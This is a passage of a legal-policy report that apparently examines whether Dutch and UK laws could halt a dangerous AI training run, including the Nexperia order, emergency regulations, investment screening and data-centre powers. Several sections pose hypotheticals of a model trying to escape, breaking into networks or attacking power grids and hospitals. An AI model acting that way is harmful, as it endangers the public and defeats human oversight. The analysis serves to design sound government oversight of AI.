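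Dutch officials travelled to Beijing for talks on 18 and 19 November. On the second day Karremans suspended the order, calling this "a constructive step". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thought pressure from the car industry might have contributed to the decision. Oualhadj, a D66 member of parliament, asked why the minister had kept the order for so long after the court had removed Zhang. Karremans answered that the court was protecting the company's interests, which might differ from the public interest in keeping chip production in Europe.

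### The dispute up to December 2026

The court's measures remained in force after the order was suspended, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. Wingtech appealed on 26 November 2025, arguing that the first rulings were procedurally flawed, Just Auto reported. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed and ordered an investigation, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026).

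Wingtech then sued Nexperia and its management in Dongguan, China, in May, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. By August the court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an equipment unit, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia has also sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain in China.

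On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber found that Wingtech had committed an "abuse of law" by trying to weaken the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech said the fines could reach €300 million. It plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

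The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials look for outside investors. Wingtech has accused them of planning an "expropriation" that would leave it with a minority stake in the business outside China. The officials deny this and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thought in November that the company's two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

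The dispute has hurt both Nexperia and Wingtech. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its remaining business has started to recover, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026), with revenue of $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 9.3% on the previous quarter. Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier.

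### Whether the order was justified

The Dutch government argues that without the order, Europe would have lost its last capacity to make this type of chip. It considered other measures and concluded that only the Goods Availability Act was suitable and proportionate. It has kept its legal advice secret, so outsiders cannot check how it ruled out the alternatives.

China claims that the Netherlands used the Act unlawfully, and Wingtech alleges discrimination against Chinese investors. They had some reason for suspicion, because the day before the order, a US rule had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on an American blacklist, which included Wingtech. But the directors had complained about specific conduct, and Taylor Wessing notes that the court was concerned about very large wafer orders that Nexperia had placed with a struggling Chinese company in which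 Zhang had a stake. This supports the government's claim that it was responding to mismanagement, though it does not settle whether the Act authorised the order.

Taylor Wessing points out that the Act does not explicitly give the minister the power to block or reverse company decisions and sets few criteria for using it, which leaves the minister wide discretion. But the Act does let the minister forbid changes to goods without permission, so the minister can block a transfer by refusing permission. The power to require changes might also allow the minister to reverse a transfer. The freeze on personnel decisions is harder to justify because staff are not goods. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

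The order can also be criticized for its results, because it was meant to secure the supply of chips but led to a shortage. Karremans replied that the crisis had exposed weaknesses that would have been greater without the intervention. He may prove right in the long run, because Nexperia kept its European factories. But the freeze failed to keep the group together, and the Chinese subsidiaries now operate largely on their own.

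### Whether the Act could stop an AI project

Most of what an AI developer needs would count as goods under the Act. Chips are physical objects, and a contract to rent computing gives the customer a claim, which is a property right. Model weights are less certain, because Dutch civil law does not generally treat data as a physical object and it is unclear who, if anyone, holds a property right in them. But the Nexperia order was meant to protect know-how as well as factories, so a minister would probably claim that the Act covers weights too. The minister could also freeze the drives that store the weights.

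The Act's wording could support a halt to training. Every training step changes the model's weights, so an order forbidding changes to them would stop training if a court read the order literally. An order could also require a data centre to change how it uses its chips, for example by switching them off.

The Act's purpose is a bigger obstacle. Dutch administrative law forbids officials to use a power for any purpose other than the one it was granted for, and this power exists to keep goods available. If the minister issued an order simply because he thought a model was too dangerous to build, the developer could argue that the order had nothing to do with supply. The minister's best answer would be that the model threatened other supplies, such as electricity or medicines. Article 2 does not clearly require the goods named in the order to be the ones that might run short, and the emergency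 need only be conceivable. A judge might accept this argument if tests showed that the model could disable a power grid, but would probably not accept it if the danger were vaguer.

The Act would be better used to stop a developer from evading a halt ordered under another law. An order like the one against Nexperia could forbid a Dutch company to send its weights, chips or research abroad. Such an order would fit the Act's purpose much better, since it would keep valuable technology in the country.

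The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, though, so a Dutch order would more likely concern case 2, in which a foreign company rents machines in the country and could resume the run elsewhere. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries broke away even though the minister had authority over the company's headquarters, which the minister would not have over a foreign company's.

Compensation could also be expensive. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or $240 million over the 50 days that the Nexperia order lasted. The developer might claim further losses from a delayed release. The Commission's powers under the AI Act carry no such duty to compensate.

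The owner's home government might retaliate as well. Few AI developers have anything like the Dongguan plant, whose closure can stop car factories on other continents, but an American developer may provide cloud services and models that European companies depend on. Washington could restrict access to these, or to the chips that European data centres need. When it sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026, foreign users lost access within hours. The Netherlands would also lack the help it had in 2025, when the United States raised Nexperia's chips in its negotiations with China.

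A government might still be able to keep a short halt in place despite this pressure. China retaliated on the fourth day, but the Dutch government kept its order for another 46 days. That would be enough time to test a model or secure its weights, but a government that wanted to stop a project for a year would have to accept the economic damage for much longer.

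## Emergency regulations under the UK Civil Contingencies Act

The Dutch government used a supply law against Nexperia because it had nothing more suitable. British ministers have broader powers under Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, which lets them make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, on almost any subject. These regulations take effect before Parliament has voted on them, and ministers could use them to order a company to stop training a model. The main difficulty would be showing that a training run is an emergency.

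### What counts as an emergency

Section 19 of the Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security.

An event threatens human welfare only if it involves, causes or may cause loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of health services, transport, communications or the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel. This list is exhaustive, according to the official *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*. A minister can add the disruption of another service or system, but only after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft order.

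The event must threaten the whole UK, one of its four nations or an English region such as London, so a danger to a single company is not enough. The event can happen abroad.

### Who makes the regulations, and when

The King makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on the advice of ministers. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, the prime minister, any secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations instead. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, the Home Secretary is expected to take charge in most cases.

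Section 21 allows emergency regulations only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, new rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need for them is urgent. Section 23 also requires each rule to be appropriate and proportionate to the part of the emergency it deals with. Whoever makes the regulations must declare at the start that the regulations meet these tests and respect human rights, and a court can later review that judgement.

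Ministers should not use Part 2 if existing law is adequate. But they may use it if relying on existing law would risk serious delay, if they cannot find out in time whether that law applies, or if that law might not be effective enough. These exceptions would help in an AI emergency, because government lawyers could easily spend days arguing over whether another statute allowed a halt.

### What they can contain and how long they last

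Emergency regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, within limits. They can ban activities, override other laws, and let officials give written or spoken orders. They can also allow the government to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation.

The regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. They can create offences only for disobeying or obstructing them. Magistrates, or sheriffs in Scotland, try these offences, and the maximum prison sentence is three months.

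A minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is in recess, it must return if necessary. Even with approval, the regulations expire 30 days after they were made. Ministers can then make new ones, which need a fresh vote.

A government could therefore stop a project for about a week without winning a vote, but keeping it stopped would take much more political support. A halt as long as the 145-day training run described earlier would need five sets of regulations, and ministers would have to show each time that the need was still urgent.

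### From the lead department to a signature

*The Amber Book* (2025), the government's crisis manual, sets out how officials prepare emergency regulations, with one ministry, the lead government department, in charge. For a dangerous AI model, this would probably be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the health or energy department could claim the lead if the model threatened hospitals or power stations. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister.

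The lead department first checks with its lawyers that no existing power would be enough. It consults the Cabinet Office's crisis staff, gets its own minister's agreement and alerts the Parliamentary Counsel, the government's specialist drafters. It then drafts the regulations and chairs a group of officials from the affected departments, while the Parliamentary Counsel review the text. Ministers approve the wording at a COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms) crisis meeting. Ministers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland should attend if the regulations affect their part of the UK, but a senior minister can skip this consultation if there is too little time.

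*The Amber Book* does not say how long any of this should take. The estimates below assume that officials already have evidence of the danger and treat the case as their top priority.

| Step | Hours | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers rule out existing powers | 6–24 | Judgement; they would have several statutes to check |
| Lead minister agrees and COBR meets | 2–6 | COBR met within hours of the Manchester synagogue attack in October 2025 |
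| Officials draft the regulations and Parliamentary Counsel review them | 12–36 | England's first COVID-19 lockdown rules took effect less than three days after the prime minister announced them |
| COBR approves the text | 2–4 | Judgement; the ministers would already be meeting |
| Signature | 1–24 | A minister can sign at once, while an Order in Council needs a Privy Council meeting |
| Officials deliver the order to the company | 1–2 | Judgement |
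| **Total** | **24–96** | |

The process would therefore probably take one to four days. Drafting is the least certain step, since nobody has ever made regulations under Part 2. If officials had a draft ready and had already checked the other statutes, those two steps might take two hours each, and the whole process about ten hours. Even four days is much less than the six weeks the European Commission would probably need to evaluate a model and request its withdrawal.

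Confusion over who is in charge could add to the delay. Ministers had promised to publish updated guidance on the role of lead departments by spring 2026, but in June the Conservative spokesman Mike Wood complained that it had still not appeared, according to Hansard's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026).

### Whether a training run could be an emergency

Suppose a developer is two months into a training run in London when tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. It has not attacked anyone, and the developer wants to continue.

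The Act defines an emergency as a situation that threatens serious damage, so the damage need not be imminent. Ministers could therefore argue that a training run producing a model nobody can contain is already an emergency, though the developer would say that none is even "about to occur". But the ministers' argument would also cover a chemical plant or a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, and nobody thinks these put Britain in a permanent state of emergency. A court would probably want evidence that something had made the danger more immediate, such as an attempt by the model to escape or a plan to connect it to the internet the following week. Without such evidence, ministers would also find it hard to show that regulations were urgently needed.

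The list of harms is less of a problem because it covers many of the worst things people fear from AI, including engineered diseases and attacks on banks, hospitals or the power grid. It covers mass unemployment, election manipulation and the theft of state secrets only if they lead to one of the listed harms.

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July would not have qualified as an emergency by itself, even if the company had been British, because it was far from causing serious damage to a whole region. Ministers would have had to argue that it revealed a model likely to do something much worse.

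The Act's security provision covers only war, which includes armed conflict, and terrorism as defined in the Terrorism Act 2000, so it would not cover an accident. Seriously disrupting an electronic system can count as terrorism, but only if it is done or threatened to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A developer that loses control of its model has no such cause, and a court is unlikely to find that the model has one. The provision could apply if terrorists stole a model and used it to attack the country. A hostile state's cyber-attack might not count as war unless it was part of an armed conflict.

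Part 2 would very probably support a halt once a model had begun to attack essential services. It might support one if a model had escaped and could plausibly attack them. A worrying test result alone would probably not be enough, although a halt would be most useful at that stage.

### A draft regulation

If ministers were satisfied that there was an emergency, the regulations themselves could be short. The table outlines what they might contain.

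| Provision | Basis in the Act | Limit or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Statement describing the emergency and declaring that the legal tests are met | Section 20(5) | Gives the developer specific claims to challenge |
| Application to London and any other region with relevant staff or machines | Section 23(2) | Officials may not know where all the machines are |
| Ban on training, running, copying or transferring the named model | Section 22(3)(h) | Must allow the work needed to make the model safe |
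| Power for officials to instruct the developer and its data-centre operators | Section 22(3)(a) | Instructions must serve the purpose of the regulations |
| Power to enter premises, switch off machines and seize drives holding the weights | Section 22(3), including (b) | Must respect property rights; a court may expect compensation |
| Duty on managers to disclose where every copy is | Section 22(3) | Hard to verify |
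| Offence of disobeying or obstructing | Section 22(3)(i) | At most three months in prison |
| Appointment of a coordinator for each region | Section 24 | Compulsory, even if the coordinator has little to do |
| Expiry after 30 days | Section 26 | Renewal needs new regulations |

This outline appears to stay within the Act's limits. Targeting one company poses no obvious problem, because the Act allows regulations to be limited to specified circumstances, and a narrow ban is easier to defend as proportionate than a ban on all large training runs.

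The penalties are weak. Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, argues that limits like the three-month maximum prison sentence make the Act inadequate for a major war. The penalties might also fail to deter a company with billions of pounds at stake, although its managers would probably want to avoid prison. Since 2015, fines in magistrates' courts in England and Wales have had no upper limit, except where a particular law sets one. In any case, officials could enter the building and turn off the machines themselves.

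Actions taken under the regulations remain valid after the regulations lapse. A ban on training would end after 30 days at most, but if officials had destroyed a model's weights, the company could not get them back. Destruction would be hard to justify as proportionate if officials could lock the drives away instead.

The regulations would work best in case 1, where the developer and its machines are both in Britain. They would not remove the limits on reaching a foreign developer in cases 2 and 3. If Google DeepMind trained a model on machines in the United States, ministers could forbid its London staff to work on the model, but colleagues in California could continue training it.

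### Why nobody has used Part 2

According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), governments prefer emergency powers written for a particular sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already examined those powers and the people who must use or obey them know how they work. Mason cites another explanation from the legal scholar Clive Walker, that politicians dislike admitting a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to accept the scrutiny that comes with Part 2.

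The COVID-19 pandemic was the most obvious occasion to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The government instead based its lockdown rules for England on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in six days. The 1984 Act suited ministers better because urgent regulations under it can last 28 days without a vote, not counting recesses. But Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the virus did not qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act because ministers had known about it too early. Mason writes that the reasons for the government's choice "remain disputed".

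In an AI emergency, a developer could use Rees-Mogg's argument to say that ministers had plenty of time to legislate, because people have warned about dangerous models for years and MPs have already debated a dedicated shutdown power. But the Act does not require an emergency to be unexpected. The need for new rules must be urgent, and it can be urgent even if the government failed to act earlier.

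The preference for sector-specific powers also makes less sense for AI, because Britain has no emergency law written for it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel said in the June debate that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre. Ministers have no such power in ordinary times, but Part 2 would let them create one in a serious enough emergency. James Frith, the minister who replied, talked about Britain's access to AI technology and did not mention the Act.

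### The 2026 review

The Cabinet Office invited views on the Act between 14 July and 4 October 2026, ahead of a formal review due in 2027. It asked whether the conditions for using Part 2 were still appropriate and how well the powers worked in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The government promised to respond within 12 weeks of the closing date, so its response is due by 27 December unless it explains a delay.

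The review follows a recommendation from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government consider using Part 2 as a temporary framework at the start of a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass a more specific law with proper safeguards. That approach would suit AI well, though the inquiry was thinking of pandemics and the questions about Part 2 do not mention AI. Any change to the Act would need new legislation.

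The government is also planning a Defence Readiness Bill, which Mason expects no earlier than 2027. It would give ministers reserve powers for an "escalation towards a war", according to the House of Lords Library, so it may not cover an accident at an AI company.

### Passing a new law in a day

Parliament can sometimes act almost as quickly as ministers. In spring 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which are very hard to restart once they go cold. On Friday 11 April the government recalled Parliament from its Easter recess. Both Houses met the next day and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025, which became law that evening.

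The steel Act lets a minister order a steel company to keep using its equipment, and take control of the equipment if necessary. Officials can enter premises by force, and disobedience carries up to two years in prison. As with Nexperia, the aim was to keep factories running, but Parliament could pass a similar law to stop a training run.

Unlike emergency regulations, such a law would not require ministers to prove that there was an emergency as the 2004 Act defines it, so Parliament could act on a test result alone. The law could also halt development for months without renewal and set heavier penalties.

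The single day overstates how quickly Parliament could pass a law in an emergency, however. The government had been negotiating with Jingye for months and had time to prepare. The bill also passed the Commons without a vote, whereas a bill to stop a leading AI company might meet serious opposition, especially if the evidence of danger was secret.

Public debate would also warn the developer. An AI company could send its model weights abroad before the debate ended, whereas Jingye could not have moved a blast furnace that quickly. Ministers could avoid this by making emergency regulations first, if the danger met the Act's conditions, and then asking Parliament for a longer-lasting law. If Parliament acted as quickly as it did over steel, the new law could be in force before the first vote on the regulations was due.

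## The UK National Security and Investment Act and other existing powers

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a single minister can give a company binding orders for months without any vote, whereas emergency regulations last only a week without Parliament's approval. But the minister can act only when somebody gains control of a company or an asset, and a developer can train a dangerous model without any such acquisition.

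### From a deal to an order

The Act calls gaining control a "trigger event". An investor gains control of a company when its share of the stock or votes rises above 25% or 50% or reaches 75%, or when it gets enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution. An investor also gains control by becoming able "materially to influence" the company's policy. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it or to direct how others use it. Assets include land, movable property such as chips, and commercially valuable information such as source code, algorithms and software. Model weights almost certainly count as information of this kind.

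In 17 sensitive areas, including AI, a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before crossing one of the share or voting thresholds. A deal completed without approval is void. Buyers of assets and investors who gain only material influence do not have to notify the government, but the minister can still review their deals.

| Step | What the minister needs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
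| Decision on a notified deal | An accepted notice from the buyer | 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in |
| Call-in for a full review | Reasonable suspicion of a trigger event, planned or completed, that may create a national security risk | For a completed deal, 6 months after the minister learns of it and normally no more than 5 years after it happened |
| Interim order | A reasonable view that the order is necessary and proportionate to protect the review | Any time during the review |
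| Final order | A finding that the deal probably creates a risk, and a reasonable view that the order is necessary and proportionate to deal with it | 30 working days from the call-in, plus 45 if the minister extends the review, plus any extension the buyer accepts |

Both kinds of order can require people to do or stop doing particular things, appoint someone to supervise a company's activities, and forbid recipients from revealing the order's contents. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, makes the decision. Louise Haigh was named to that post in July 2026, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026).

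Once there is a trigger event, the minister can sign an interim order on the same day as the call-in notice, and has to consider the company's objections only before making a final order. *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (UK government, 2022) explains that the government need not publish anything about a deal until it makes a final order. A company might therefore get no warning. Officials would still have to identify the trigger event and write down their reasons, which would probably take one to three days. The order could then stay in force throughout a review of 75 working days, or about 15 weeks. The review can take longer because time the minister spends waiting for information doesn't count towards the limit.

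The penalties are also much heavier than the three-month maximum prison sentence under emergency regulations. Disobeying an order can bring five years in prison, or a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. The minister can add a daily penalty of up to 0.1% of turnover or £200,000. A company that defied an order for a year could in theory owe more than 40% of its annual turnover, compared with the 3% ceiling on fines for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

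An order can cover conduct abroad by UK nationals and residents, UK companies, and anyone "carrying on business in the United Kingdom". An American developer with a London office might therefore have to obey an order in California too, though Britain could enforce it only against people and property within its reach.

### Why training alone is not a trigger event

The minister can make an interim order under the Act only after calling in a trigger event, in which someone gains control of a company or asset. Training a model on machines the company already owns is not a trigger event, because the company makes the weights itself and does not acquire them from anyone. The minister therefore cannot make an interim order, however dangerous the model is. Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind cannot be called in either, because the Act covers only acquisitions from 12 November 2020 onward.

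Frontier projects do involve a lot of deals, however, and some of them would count.

| Event | Is it a trigger event? | What an order could do |
|---|---|---|
| New investment round | Only if an investor crosses a threshold or gains material influence | Block the stake, or limit the investor's votes and access to technology |
| Licence of model weights | Probably, because the licensee gains a right to use them | Block the licence or restrict how the licensee uses the weights |
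| Purchase of chips | Yes on the Act's wording, if the chips are in the UK or support activities there | Block the purchase, and perhaps restrict what the buyer does with the chips |
| Lease of a data centre | Yes on the Act's wording | Block the lease, and perhaps restrict what the tenant does there |
| Past deal | Yes, if the time limits have not run out | Impose conditions or force a sale |

An interim order can only prevent, reverse or limit "pre-emptive action", meaning steps that might prejudice the minister's review. Sending weights to a foreign buyer before the review ends is an obvious example, but continuing a training run is a doubtful one, because the minister could still block the sale afterwards. If the minister can freeze the transfer, there is only a weak case for stopping the run on the ground that each further week of training makes the technology more dangerous to hand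 over.

A final order has to address a risk that arises from the deal. Suppose a pension fund buys 30% of a London developer whose model is very good at hacking. The minister could review the purchase, but the risk would not arise from it, because the model would be just as dangerous without the fund's investment. If the buyer were a company close to a hostile state, the minister could plausibly block the investment or bar the buyer from accessing the model's weights. In either case, the developer could continue training.

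The argument for a halt is stronger for chips and data centres. If a developer leases a building full of chips to train a dangerous model, the lease gives it the means to create the danger. The minister could therefore argue that the risk arises from the lease, and forbid the developer to train the model there. This might even work in case 2, where a foreign developer rents machines in Britain, because a rental contract gives the customer a right to use them.

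The developer would answer that the danger comes from the training and would be the same on machines it had owned for years. It could add that, read literally, the Act makes almost every business purchase of equipment a trigger event, and that Parliament intended it for screening acquisitions. No minister is known to have used the Act to stop training, so it is hard to say who would win. The courts have so far deferred to the government. In February 2025 the High Court refused the first request to suspend a final order, saying it must show "great respect" to the government's judgement on national security, according to DWF's *UK High Court refuses first ever request for interim relief* (2025).

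That case concerned Future Technology Devices International, a Glasgow chip designer. A Chinese-backed company bought 80.2% of the firm in December 2021, before the Act took effect on 4 January 2022, and the government ordered it to sell the stake almost three years later. The power to call in deals that predate the Act normally runs out in early January 2027. For a well-publicised deal, the six-month limit will usually matter more, because ministers would struggle to show that they had only recently learned of it.

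### The Newport and Manchester orders

The best-known order under the Act also involved Nexperia, three years before the Dutch government froze its assets. On 5 July 2021 Nexperia raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a chip plant in south Wales, from 14% to 100%. Ministers called in the deal for review on 25 May 2022, and on 16 November they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company within a set period.

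The government was concerned that Nexperia might bring back work on compound semiconductors, which are made from materials other than plain silicon and have military uses, and that the technology could then leave Britain. It was also concerned that the plant's location could give Nexperia access to expertise in a nearby group of semiconductor companies. Nexperia agreed in November 2023 to sell the plant to Vishay, an American chipmaker, for $177 million, and completed the sale in March 2024. The plant kept operating under Nexperia for almost 16 months after the order, because the order concerned ownership.

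An order of 20 July 2022 came closer to AI. It blocked the University of Manchester from licensing SCAMP, a vision-sensing technology, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. SCAMP processes images inside the camera sensor, which makes it useful for robots and drones, and ministers thought it could help build military capabilities. The order covered a technology licence rather than the purchase of a company or a machine, so it is a good precedent for stopping a transfer of model weights, but it did not stop the university from developing the technology further.

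### How often ministers intervene

The government received a record 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). It called in 60 deals and made nine final orders, down from 17 the year before. Eight let the deal go ahead with conditions. The ninth blocked a transfer of assets from Versarien, a British graphene maker, to a Chinese-backed venture, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*. Three of the orders involved data infrastructure.

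Clifford Chance notes that reviews that ended in a final order took a median of 122 working days from notification, or about five and a half months. That is longer than many training runs, so the interim order is the only part of the Act that could work in time in an emergency. Officials also found 42 possible cases of buyers completing a deal without the required approval, but the government fined nobody and accepted assurances that it would not happen again.

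The government plans to change which AI companies the notification requirement covers. The current definition includes those that research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Most frontier developers probably meet it, since their models can recognise objects in images and find software flaws. In July 2025 the government proposed extending the definition to more work that creates or improves AI capabilities, and dropping companies that only use off-the-shelf AI tools.

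Some respondents thought the draft was still too broad, and a few wanted a threshold based on computing power. In its reply of 12 March 2026, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government promised to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems. It will exclude routine business use, licensed third-party systems and some minor modifications and testing. It had also proposed to add all data centres that one company operates for others. The changes need secondary legislation, which was still outstanding when RUSI published its commentary on 28 September. The old definitions remain in force until that legislation takes effect.

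A narrower definition would affect only who has to notify, and ministers could still call in any deal that meets the Act's general test. The government is also considering exempting some reorganisations within a corporate group, which can currently be trigger events. For example, the minister might currently be able to review a move of DeepMind from one Alphabet subsidiary to another.

### Other powers already in force

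The UK has several other laws that let authorities give orders to technology companies. Each applies under its own conditions, and none gives a general power to stop AI development.

| Power | Trigger | Could it stop training? | Could it stop a public service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sending controlled technology abroad | No | Perhaps for some foreign users |
| Online Safety Act court orders | Breach of a safety duty and a risk of harm to people in the UK | No | Yes, within the UK |
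| Data protection enforcement notice | Breach of data protection law | Only where it relies on unlawful use of personal data | Yes, on the same condition |
| Telecoms security directions | National security risk from a supplier to public telecoms networks | No | No |
| Electricity directions and orders | Energy shortage, or an emergency likely to disrupt electricity | Only by cutting the power | Only by cutting the power |

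**Export controls** apply to listed goods, software and technology, including files sent electronically. Officials can also tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence if it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in certain countries, including China. Such a notice resembles the American one that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But British law does not generally treat giving technology to a foreign employee inside the UK as an export, so ministers could not have copied the part of the American order that shut out foreign staff. The controls would be more useful for keeping model weights in Britain while another order stopped the training.

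**The Online Safety Act 2023** lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop working with a service, or internet providers and app stores to block it. Ofcom can seek an interim order before finishing its investigation if a breach is likely and the possible harm is too serious for it to wait. The Act was written for search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content, and it left out some one-to-one chatbots. Ministers promised in February 2026 to bring all chatbots under its rules on illegal content. Even so, a model's ability to hack would not in itself breach the Act, and a block would apply only in the UK.

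**Data protection law** gives Britain roughly the power that Italy used against ChatGPT. The regulator can ban a company from processing personal data, and in urgent cases it can require compliance after 24 hours. In October 2023 it sent Snap a preliminary notice over Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, and warned that the company might have to stop offering it to British users. Snap revised its risk assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a ban. A notice could stop a training run that depended on unlawfully used personal data, but the developer could remove the data and start again.

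**Telecoms security law** lets ministers tell network operators to stop using a particular supplier. They used this power in October 2022 to order operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. They could tell BT to stop using a certain AI model in its network, but the model's developer could keep serving everyone else. Under the older Communications Act 2003, a minister can have Ofcom suspend or restrict a network provider on public safety or national security grounds. Cutting off the provider that connects a data centre could take a chatbot and the provider's other customers offline, but the data centre's chips could keep training a model without an outside connection.

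**Electricity law** gives ministers relevant powers under two Acts. The Energy Act 1976 lets them restrict the use of electricity to save energy, and gives them wider powers in a supply emergency. Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets them instruct electricity companies to take specific steps to limit the effects of an emergency that may disrupt supplies. If a model threatened the grid, a minister could plausibly use section 96 to tell a network company to disconnect the data centre running it. Section 96 would not apply to a model that threatened hospitals or banks unless electricity supplies were also at risk.

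The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add powers over data centres themselves.

### What the AI Security Institute can get by agreement

The AI Security Institute, the government's best source of information about frontier models, has no legal powers. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and look for ways round their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed cooperation agreements with the government, and the institute has tested several of their models before release.

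This access can lead to changes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. But each company decides which models to share, when, and with how much access. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before giving the institute access to it. The institute could not have delayed the release, and it cannot require a company to share a model.

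If UK government testers found that an unreleased model was too dangerous to keep training, they could ask the developer to stop and warn ministers. The developer might well agree, since it would have the same test results and a reputation to protect. If it refused, ministers would need a statutory power to stop the training. The test results could help them show that there was an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act or, if there were a deal covered by the National Security and Investment Act, a risk to national security. Using the results this way might make other companies less willing to share their models.

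## The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rejected shutdown power

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let British ministers give national security orders to data centres. By 5 December 2026 it had almost finished its passage through Parliament but had not received Royal Assent, the formal step that makes a bill law, so none of it was in force. While Parliament was considering the bill, MPs and peers asked for a separate power to shut down dangerous AI, and the government refused.

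The government introduced the Bill in November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and a Lords committee began examining it on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If the two Houses agree then, Royal Assent could follow within days. The law firm Travers Smith notes in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that many of the reforms would still need secondary legislation before taking effect.

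### Bringing data centres under regulation

The Bill extends 2018 regulations that require companies running essential services, such as energy and water, to protect their computer systems. It adds data centres, firms that manage other companies' IT, and critical suppliers. As introduced, it covered data centres with computing equipment rated at 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if the owner uses the centre only for its own business.

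A frontier training run would need far more power than that. A modern AI chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need about 130 megawatts. A developer training in its own building would reach the higher threshold with roughly 7,700 chips.

Data centre operators would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency, would also receive the reports. These could give ministers an early warning if a model broke into the data centre's own systems. They would help less if the model attacked someone else, because an operator that rents out machines often cannot see what its customers run on them.

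### Whom ministers could direct

Part 4 of the Bill lets ministers give binding directions on national security grounds. In September the government proposed widening this power, in amendments printed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). The two Houses were still exchanging changes in late November, so the final wording may differ. With the September amendments, Part 4 would allow two kinds of direction.

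| | Clause 43 direction | Vendor-related direction |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | A compromise, or threatened compromise, of systems the recipient uses for essential work | Another company's goods, services or facilities, used with those systems |
| Who can receive one | Regulated companies, including data centres, and others that ministers name in regulations | Companies that ministers name in regulations |
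| Legal test | A national security risk; the direction must be necessary and proportionate | Same |
| Possible use against AI | Ordering a data centre to disconnect machines | Ordering a hospital to stop using a particular model |

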